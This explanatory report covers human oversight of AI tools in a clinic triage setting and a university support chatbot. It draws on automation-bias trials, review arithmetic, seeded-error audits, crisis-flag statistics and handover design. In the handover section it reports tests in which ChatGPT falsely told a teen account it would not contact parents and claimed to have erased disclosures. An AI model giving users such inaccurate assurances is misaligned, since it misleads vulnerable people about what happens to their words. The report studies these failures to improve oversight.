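*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a randomised trial of this problem, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out in the protocol *Trust or Verify?*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

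Physicians scored 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the model's advice was sound for both groups in three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three, where it would average about 23 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some may never have seen the errors.

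The trial was small and used fictitious patients. The model's error rate of one in two was far higher than a clinic would tolerate, which could have made physicians more suspicious than they would be of a more reliable tool. No group worked without the model, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. There was also no untrained group, so the training may have helped, though clearly not enough.

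Evidence from live care is more reassuring but harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The trial found no systematic differences between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't. This is evidence against physicians copying its output wholesale. But the notes would also look the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show how they dealt with its mistakes.

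### What review costs and what it catches

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors stop 30 and let 20 through. Reviewing all 1,000 recommendations takes about 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 33 hours at two minutes each.

Anyone can use this arithmetic to quickly test a claim that review is meaningful. If a deployer says that one person checks 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, she has at most 29 seconds for each, without a break. At 240 words a minute, she can read about 115 words in that time, so she may not finish the patient's message, let alone have time to think about it. The deployer must then hire more reviewers or stop describing the review as meaningful.

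Careful review can work well. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, so 1,000 notes would take 75 hours.

Reviewers also change recommendations that were correct. If they wrongly change 2% of the 950 correct ones, they add 19 errors to the 20 they missed. Review has then reduced the total from 50 to 39, a much smaller benefit than the 60% catch rate suggests. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

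c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they spoil. With e at 5% and c at 60%, f has to be below about 3.2%. If the model improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, f has to be below 0.6%, which is a lot to ask of a tired nurse.

A missed emergency does far more harm than a false alarm, so the clinic could let a nurse raise a message's urgency on her own but require a second nurse to agree before she lowers an "emergency" label.

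### Whether the model does better alone

Several trials have found that professionals with access to a model do no better than the model alone, or do worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

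Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) got a better result in *From Tool to Teammate* by changing how people used the model. They gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with the physicians' and commented on both. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the model after answering, and 85% when they consulted it first. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that used it.

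The wider evidence shows a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, person or AI. Their 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found the same pattern.

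AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also demanding, because a deployer has to choose between the person and the AI before knowing which will do better. Even so, a clinic can't assume that adding a nurse to a good model will combine the strengths of both. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they caution that those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

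None of this justifies removing the nurse. The diagnostic trials gave the model a complete written case, whereas a nurse can ring a patient and ask when the pain began. The clinic could therefore have the assistant search every message for danger signs while the nurse spends her time finding out what the messages leave out.

### Judging before seeing the answer

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that having reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the model's can reduce over-reliance. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between physicians who saw the model's answer before making their own judgement and those who saw it after, and the physicians who saw it first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the model was usually right, so deferring to it usually helped. The trial didn't test which order protects people better when the model's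 advice is wrong.

Reviewers who record their own answer before seeing the model's can still defer to the model when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered skin disease questions before and after seeing a model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones. In 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer.

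The model's answer also has to be independent of the reviewer's. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's view. Even so, when physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. Leaving the reviewer's answer out of the prompt is safer, because a model that repeats that answer can't catch the mistakes in it.

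The main drawback for the clinic is that a nurse who labels every message herself has already done the triage, so the assistant saves her no time. The sorted list also reveals the assistant's labels, since a message at the bottom must be "routine". The clinic could instead take a random tenth of messages out of the list and have a nurse label them promptly without seeing the assistant's labels. This would show how often the two disagree when she judges independently.

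### Showing sources and reasons

Showing reviewers the evidence behind a recommendation gives them something to check, but Chanda and colleagues found that it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

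These groups are small, and the researchers didn't randomly assign good and bad sources, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect is easy to understand, though, because a passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without showing that the answer is correct.

Explanations have a mixed record as well. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without a model or with one of three formats of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working without the model, while a ranked list of five diagnoses brought no clear improvement. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the list's first choice 80.0% of the time, so offering several options did not keep them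 from deferring to the model.

Seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning may not help people catch its errors, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it does. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with a brief answer (30.6%). The model was also more accurate when it reasoned (80% against 75%). When the researchers compared only cases where the model's answers were equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. Part of the gain seen with reasoning may therefore have come from better advice.

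*AI Consilium* (2026) cites another experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations didn't stop biased AI advice from lowering clinicians' accuracy. However, *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. The clinic's assistant could highlight the patient's words that led to a label, so that a nurse can check the label in seconds. She should still read the whole message, because highlighting "rash" won't help her notice the chest tightness mentioned in the last line.

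### Spending more time on doubtful cases

If reviewers don't have two minutes for every recommendation, a deployer can direct their time to the ones most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of this idea with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case, based on ratings from three models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't show which cues made the difference.

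In the invented example below, reviewers catch 40% of errors when they spend 20 seconds on each recommendation and 80% when they spend two minutes. The software flags 200 of 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors.

| Review plan | Time | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds on everything | 5.6 hours | 20 | 30 |
| Two minutes on everything | 33.3 hours | 40 | 10 |
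| Two minutes on flagged cases, 20 seconds on the rest | 11.1 hours | 34 | 16 |

The mixed plan catches 85% as many errors as the slow one in a third of the time. But if the flags were no better than chance, the 200 cases would contain only ten errors, and the plan would catch 24 in the same 11.1 hours. The plan also does little to catch errors that a model makes confidently, and a green light may lead a nurse to skip the messages that contain them, so the clinic should give a random sample of unflagged messages the full two minutes too.

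### What a low override rate means

A reviewer overrides the model by rejecting or changing its output. The override rate is easy to track but hard to interpret. Suppose nurses change five of 1,000 labels, always correctly, for an override rate of 0.5%. The assistant may have made only five or six mistakes, or it may have made 50, of which the nurses missed 45.

Seeded errors can distinguish them. The clinic mixes known wrong labels into the nurses' work and counts how many they correct. If the catch rate is c, then

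estimated number of real errors = correct overrides / c

If nurses catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate c is 90%, and five overrides imply about six real errors. If they catch only five of the 50, c is 10%, and five overrides imply about 50 real errors. Both estimates are rough because they rest on only five overrides and an uncertain catch rate. If nurses caught 30 of 50 seeded errors, for example, the measured rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%.

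In *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to log what reviewers decide and why. It also advises them to consider "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

The method works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A nurse will easily catch a "routine" label on a message about crushing chest pain, so a clinic that seeded errors like that would overestimate her catch rate. The best source of seeded errors is the assistant's own past mistakes. Seeding too often also makes the nurse more alert than usual. If the clinic seeded one message in 50, it would collect 50 seeded errors in about three months.

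Seeding mustn't delay anyone's care. The clinic can use copies of old messages with the names changed, and software can reveal that a message was a test as soon as the nurse decides, before she rings anyone. The nurses should know that the clinic seeds tests, but not which messages they are. If managers use the results to punish individuals, nurses will start overriding correct labels to protect themselves.

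A high override rate needs investigation too. The model may be poor, or the nurses may distrust it after a run of false alarms. A clinician could judge a sample of overrides blind to determine whether the nurses' changes were improvements.

### The criticism that reviewers absorb the blame

Critics argue that human review protects the organisation more than the patient. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors argue that doctors are expected to rely on AI to reduce errors but are also responsible for knowing when to override it, a burden Myers calls "almost superhuman" (Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). BMJ Future Health (2026) says that making busy clinicians the final guarantors of a complex system's safety rests on the fragile assumption that they can reliably detect its errors. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein,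 Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) also treats vigilance as an unreliable safeguard.

If a clinic gives a nurse 5.6 hours to check 1,000 labels, knowing that she'll miss about 20 of the 50 errors at that speed, it has accepted those 20 errors in advance. Blaming her if one of them hurts a patient would be unfair and wouldn't make the next 1,000 labels any safer.

Some human review is only nominal. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring processes in which a manager considers a successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The rejected candidate gets less review despite needing it more. The ICO's draft impact assessment from May 2026 also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

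People usually answer that human review works when reviewers have authority, time and training. The ICO asks organisations to provide training and support, and to give staff the authority and incentives to override a system. This answer is good if the organisation can show that it has met these conditions. It can calculate how much time reviewers have, and test their authority by asking when a nurse last changed a label against a manager's wishes and what happened to her. Training alone is the weakest safeguard of the three, given how much flawed advice affected physicians who had 20 hours of training.

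The clinic should therefore record the errors it expects review to miss as its own risk and assign that risk to a named manager. The nurse is still responsible for reading carefully, but not for the pace, which she didn't set. If she catches fewer seeded errors than the clinic needs, it should give her fewer labels to check or stop using the assistant until it can do so.

### Reviewing a live support chatbot

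Counsellors can't approve each of the university chatbot's replies before a student reads it, but the university can still use human judgement before and after the conversation.

Before launch, counsellors can approve the exercises and crisis messages that staff have written. This is the most efficient kind of review because a counsellor can spend an hour on a passage that thousands of students will read, whereas a nurse has perhaps two minutes to review a label that affects one patient. Staff can also approve rules for what the chatbot may write freely, but approving a rule doesn't show that the model will follow it.

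A counsellor can read the transcript after a conversation. Suppose the chatbot has 2,000 conversations a week and each takes five minutes to read. Reading them all would take 167 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. Reading a random 100 would take about eight hours, but if 20 of the 2,000 conversations contained a dangerous reply, the sample would miss all 20 more than a third of the time. The university therefore also needs software to pick out worrying conversations. Counsellors should rate some of these before seeing the software's results, since automation bias can affect them too.

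It can also test the counsellors the way the clinic tests its nurses, by mixing invented conversations that contain a known dangerous reply into the ones they review. Others should show weeks of sympathetic replies to a student who has stopped going to seminars, with no single message that is bad on its own.

Reading transcripts the next day doesn't count as the human review that provider terms require, because by then the student has read the reply and may have acted on it. If the university tells its provider or its students that "a human reviews all conversations", it should say when that review happens. Students also need to know beforehand that staff may read what they write.

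## Monitoring after launch and handing people over to human help

A nurse who reviews labels one at a time may not notice that the assistant has been getting slightly worse since spring, so the clinic needs records that would reveal a slow decline. The university needs such records too, as well as a reliable way to connect a student in danger with a person.

### What to record, and for how long

For each message, the clinic should store the text, the label, the nurse's decision, the time of each step, and the versions of the model and the instructions. Without the versions, staff who find a mistake in June can't tell whether it began with an update in May.

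The university should store less, because students could be badly hurt if their conversations leaked or a tutor read them. It could delete ordinary conversations after 30 days, let only the counselling service open flagged ones, and keep only counts after that. But it would then miss harm that develops over a term. To detect such harm, the university could ask a few dozen students for permission to keep their conversations until the end of term and have a counsellor read them. Students who agree probably differ from those who refuse, but without this sample the university would have to store everyone's conversations or learn very little about slow harm.

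A provider's own monitoring can also cause problems. Microsoft sells a service for building healthcare chatbots that logs problematic prompts and automatically blocks a user who sends several in a short time, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Note*. This is a sensible defence against people who try to break the safeguards, but if the filter treated messages about self-harm as problematic, it could lock someone out in the middle of a crisis. Deployers should test how the filter handles such messages before launch and check the list of blocked users every day.

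### Audits and drift

A clinician should reread a random sample of messages every week, but the sample will rarely include the worst errors. Suppose the assistant and the nurse both miss two of the year's 100 emergencies, leaving them among about 8,900 routine messages. A clinician who rereads 50 of those messages a week will cover 2,600 in a year and still have an even chance of seeing neither emergency. The clinic would find more missed emergencies by again tracing patients who went to hospital soon after writing. The random sample is better for finding common errors, such as labelling same-day cases "routine".

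Drift is a gradual change in the messages, or in the people who send them, that makes an old test less relevant. Staff can watch for it by tracking how many messages arrive each week, how long they are, how many come from patients with limited English, and how many the assistant labels "emergency".

These counts also vary by chance. An assistant that raises 689 alarms a year averages about 13 a week, and anything from 6 to 20 is ordinary variation. If an update cut the average to 10, the clinic would need about five weeks of counts to have even a 50% chance of noticing. The clinic could find the same fault in an afternoon by rerunning the fixed set of messages it uses to catch unannounced updates. The counts are more useful for detecting changes outside the model, such as a new form that leads patients to write half as much.

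### When a live service changes

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings, prompts and filters that it turns on for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the non-profit Common Sense Media, ran the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch (*ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource.

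| What the answer included | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline, all 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |
| A crisis hotline, depression prompts | 63% | 3% |
| A crisis hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts | 88% | 77% |
| A crisis hotline, substance use prompts | 4% | 58% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

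A deployer that tracked only the top row would have seen a fall of three points and might have ignored it. The share of answers containing a follow-up question also fell, from almost all before the launch to 13% afterwards, so ChatGPT seldom asked whether a teenager was safe at that moment. The institute's clinical reviewers still thought much of the content was sound, and some of it better than before.

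Because the two tests ran weeks apart, the institute can't separate the effect of the new settings from the effect of any change in the underlying model. It also didn't measure how much its raters agreed, although that matters less for simple facts, such as whether an answer names a hotline. A deployer that saw these results in its own chatbot wouldn't need to know the cause before going back to the old version.

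The clinic can do that only if the old version is still available, so it should ask for a fixed version of the model with a known retirement date and plan backwards from that date. If retesting takes three months and the provider gives two months' notice, nurses may have to sort messages by hand for a month.

While both versions are available, the new one can run silently beside the old one. Staff should read the messages on which the two versions disagree. Each version might catch 291 of 300 emergencies, but the new one might miss six that the old one caught. If all six patients have diabetes, the clinic's nurses, who know the old version's weakness, won't know about this new one.

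### Incidents and the authority to stop

Because models repeat their errors, one incident often means there are others. If the assistant labelled a worsening asthma attack "routine", staff should search recent messages from other patients with asthma and ring anyone who may still be in danger. They should then tell the patient what happened and record the incident, including which versions were running and what staff changed in response. They should also report it to the provider, and may need to report it to a regulator. Staff should handle near misses the same way, because a nurse who caught one error may miss the next.

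Stopping conditions only work if someone can apply them in time. A dangerous fault in the university's chatbot may well appear at night, when the manager who controls it is asleep. The counsellor on duty should be able to switch it off and know that nobody will punish her for stopping it by mistake. Turning it back on should require a second person who wasn't responsible for the launch. The clinic should also turn its assistant off on a quiet morning to check that its nurses can still sort messages by hand.

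### What a crisis flag means

Suppose a support service has 100,000 weekly users. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, 150 of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 135 of these people and misses 15. If its specificity is 99%, it correctly clears 99% of the other 99,850 users and wrongly flags about 1,000. The share of flags that are correct is

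135 / (135 + 999) ≈ 12%

About seven in eight flags are wrong, even though the detector classifies 99% of users correctly. People without the signs it looks for outnumber people with them by more than 600 to one, so a small error rate among the larger group produces most of the flags. Some of the 1,000 people flagged wrongly will still need help, such as a student who has suicidal thoughts but no plan.

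About seven flags arrive in an average hour. If a trained reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, the service needs at least two reviewers on duty day and night, which is about nine full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and busy evenings. At the university, with 20,000 weekly users, the same detector would produce about 227 flags a week, 27 of them correct.

The detector will raise many more false alarms if the supplier's 99% refers to messages instead of people. If each user sends 20 messages a week and the errors are independent, each week it will wrongly flag about 18% of users who show no signs, or 18,000 people.

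A stricter threshold or a second check reduces false alarms, but either one misses more people who need help. In this table, the stricter detector has 70% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The reviewer passes on 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones.

| Method | People correctly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags correct | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 135 | 999 | 12% | 15 |
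| Stricter detector | 105 | 100 | 51% | 45 |
| Original detector, then a reviewer | 122 | 50 | 71% | 28 |

Most flags are false alarms, so the response also has to suit people who are not at risk. The chatbot can ask everyone it flags whether they are thinking about suicide and offer them a person to talk to. But the Youth AI Safety Institute warns that teenagers may stop reading such referrals if they see them too often. It found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder where the institute's experts thought none was necessary.

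Automatically calling the police or a relative would be far more harmful. The service would alarm about 1,000 households a week by mistake, and nearly three in ten alerts would still be wrong after the review in the table. Human crisis services typically contact emergency services only when harm is imminent or under way and they can't agree on a less invasive safety plan with the person, according to the scoping review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*.

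No threshold catches everyone, so the link to a person should be visible throughout every conversation.

### A handover procedure

The university should start a handover whenever a student asks for a person, mentions suicide or self-harm, describes danger from someone else, or shows signs of psychosis. The handover should go ahead even if the student later retracts what they said. In one of the institute's tests, someone using a 13-year-old's account described three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, although it also recommended talking to an adult.

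The chatbot should explain what will happen briefly and plainly, for example: "I'm worried about your safety. I'm a computer program, and I'd like a counsellor to join us now. She'll be able to read this conversation. Are you safe where you are?" It mustn't promise secrecy the university can't guarantee. In another test, ChatGPT told the user of a teenager's account that it wouldn't contact parents, even though parental notifications were on.

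A chatbot that only shows a telephone number leaves the student to make the call. *Social prescribing for suicide prevention* calls this signposting and contrasts it with a warm referral, in which one helper hands the person over to another with the person present. For the chatbot, a warm referral would mean that a counsellor reads the recent messages and joins the same conversation, so the student doesn't have to start again. The chatbot should stay until the counsellor has replied. If nobody answers within two minutes, the software should ring the next person on the rota and give the student a crisis line to call in the meantime.

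Human help also has to be available at night. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* describes Krisenchat, a German messaging service for children and young people, whose volunteer counsellors have a background in health or social work. When a user is acutely suicidal, the counsellors contact a team of doctors, psychologists, psychotherapists and social workers who are on call at all hours. One university may not be able to afford such a team, but several could share one. Crisis numbers must also be right for the student's location, which may be another country during the holidays.

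For students under 18, the university should decide beforehand when to contact a parent and what to do if the student is unsafe at home. One of the institute's test characters, Amara, was a suicidal 14-year-old who wrote that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An automatic alert could put a child like her at greater risk, so a counsellor should ask whether it is safe to involve the family and follow child protection procedures if it isn't.

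The counsellor should contact the student again the next day and within a week. If the student doesn't reply, the procedure should specify who will try next and how soon someone will visit.

### Whether handovers lead to help

Most of the evidence comes from services run by people. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study by Gould and colleagues of 654 callers whom a US crisis line had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% had followed up on the referral, including 76.7% of those already in treatment and 26.1% of the others. The calls date from 2006 and 2007, and the reviewers considered the study at high risk of bias.

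If 42% of the 135 people the detector correctly flagged followed up a referral, 57 of the original 150 would reach help. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 95% would add about three people, while raising the follow-up rate from 42% to 60% would add 24. The university may therefore gain more from improving the handover than from improving the detector.

Warm transfers probably raise that rate, though the evidence is indirect. *Screening and Referral Care Delivery Services and Unmet Health-Related Social Needs* reviews studies of referrals for needs such as education and childcare. In one, 41% of families given a direct referral connected their child with an education service, compared with 18% given an indirect one. In another, the share of patients who reached the service rose from 5% to 75% after staff switched to direct referrals. But in a third, adding on-site help to an indirect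 referral didn't clearly increase use of the outside service (21.4% compared with 17.4%).

*Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care* reports an experiment in which 560 people watched videos of mental health referrals. The odds of accepting were 1.43 times higher with a warm handover by video than with an ordinary referral. The choices were hypothetical, and 78.8% of participants said they would accept the referral they saw.

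An automated message might also help people contact a crisis service. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a Dutch randomised trial of a brief automated intervention, modelled on an earlier study in the mental health app Koko. The university should measure the same kind of result, whether students speak to someone, instead of counting how often its chatbot displays a helpline number.

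### Parental alerts and trusted contacts

OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, include alerts for parents who link their accounts to their teenager's. When the software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the conversation and contact the parents if they see signs of acute distress. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise false alarms, which it considered better than staying silent. It was still working out when to contact emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent.

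Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched for adults in May 2026, depends more on consent. The contact has to accept an invitation, and ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify that person. Reviewers aim to check each alert within an hour. OpenAI says the contact learns that self-harm came up but doesn't see the conversation.

Other companies have followed. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) reports that Meta announced alerts to parents in July 2026 about conversations with its AI assistant. Engadget's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* reports that Meta is vague about the exact threshold for an alert and doesn't share what the teenager wrote. In November, *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that Google appeared to be building similar alerts into its Gemini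 chatbot.

OpenAI's parental alerts did poorly in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. Testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered four alerts in total. One arrived three hours after the first crisis message, and another arrived three days after.

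OpenAI disputes the results, arguing that most of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that linking accounts can take hours because the company checks the adult's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. The check is reasonable, since linking a child to the wrong adult could be dangerous. But the institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours, so the delay doesn't explain every missing alert.

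The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. Four alerts are weak evidence, but a provider would have a reason to design alerts that way. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them each week would produce more than ten million false flags. Waiting for repeated signs would reduce that number but could miss a teenager's first disclosure.

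Many people may never hear of Trusted Contact. NPR (2026) found that ChatGPT didn't mention it to a new user, and OpenAI confirmed that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no figures. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that she wants to see research on the feature's effects before she believes it is saving lives.

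The feature is available only on personal ChatGPT accounts, according to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, but the university could invite every student to name a contact when they first log in. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the offer should ideally come before an emergency.

### Privacy and the duty to act

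An automatic alert can bring help to someone who would have refused it. But students who know about the alerts may stop writing openly, which would leave the university unaware of the danger.

If detection works equally well with both approaches, automatic alerts reach more at-risk students than offers of help only when the share who keep writing openly is larger than the share who would accept an offer. For example, if alerts cause half of these students to stop writing openly, alerts reach more students than offers would if 42% would accept, but fewer if 60% would. The university can measure how many students accept offers and ask what would stop them from writing honestly.

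Reaching a relative also may not help the student. Lockman points out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and an unexpected call from a frightened parent could reinforce that belief. The best rule is probably to ask the student first, and act without consent only when a trained person judges that the danger is imminent and can't agree on a safer plan with the student. The university should explain this rule, and what staff can read, before the first conversation.

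Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) notes that ChatGPT wasn't bound by the mandatory reporting rules that apply to human therapists. The university's counsellors may have reporting duties once they read a disclosure, and some laws separately require a crisis protocol. Avoiding those duties by never reading flagged conversations would protect the university but leave the student worse off.

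### Withdrawing a service

A deployer may have to withdraw a service because it failed a safety check, lost its funding or depended on a model the provider retired. In an emergency, the university should replace the chatbot with a message that explains the shutdown and connects students to a staffed line. Counsellors should contact everyone with an open handover, since some students may have been waiting for a reply when the chatbot stopped.

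The university should announce a planned closure several weeks ahead and avoid exam periods and holidays. The chatbot can notify frequent users and offer each a conversation with a counsellor. If 1% of its 20,000 weekly users need half an hour each, the counselling service will need 100 hours of counsellors' time before the closing date. The university could close the open-ended conversation first and the rest of the chatbot later.

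Afterwards, the old web address should lead to human help for at least a year, because some students will return to it at night out of habit. The university should delete the conversations when it promised to, except for records it must keep for students still receiving care. It should also track whether requests for counselling rise. If they don't, some students may have recovered or turned to friends, but others may have taken the same problems to a general-purpose chatbot that can't contact the university.
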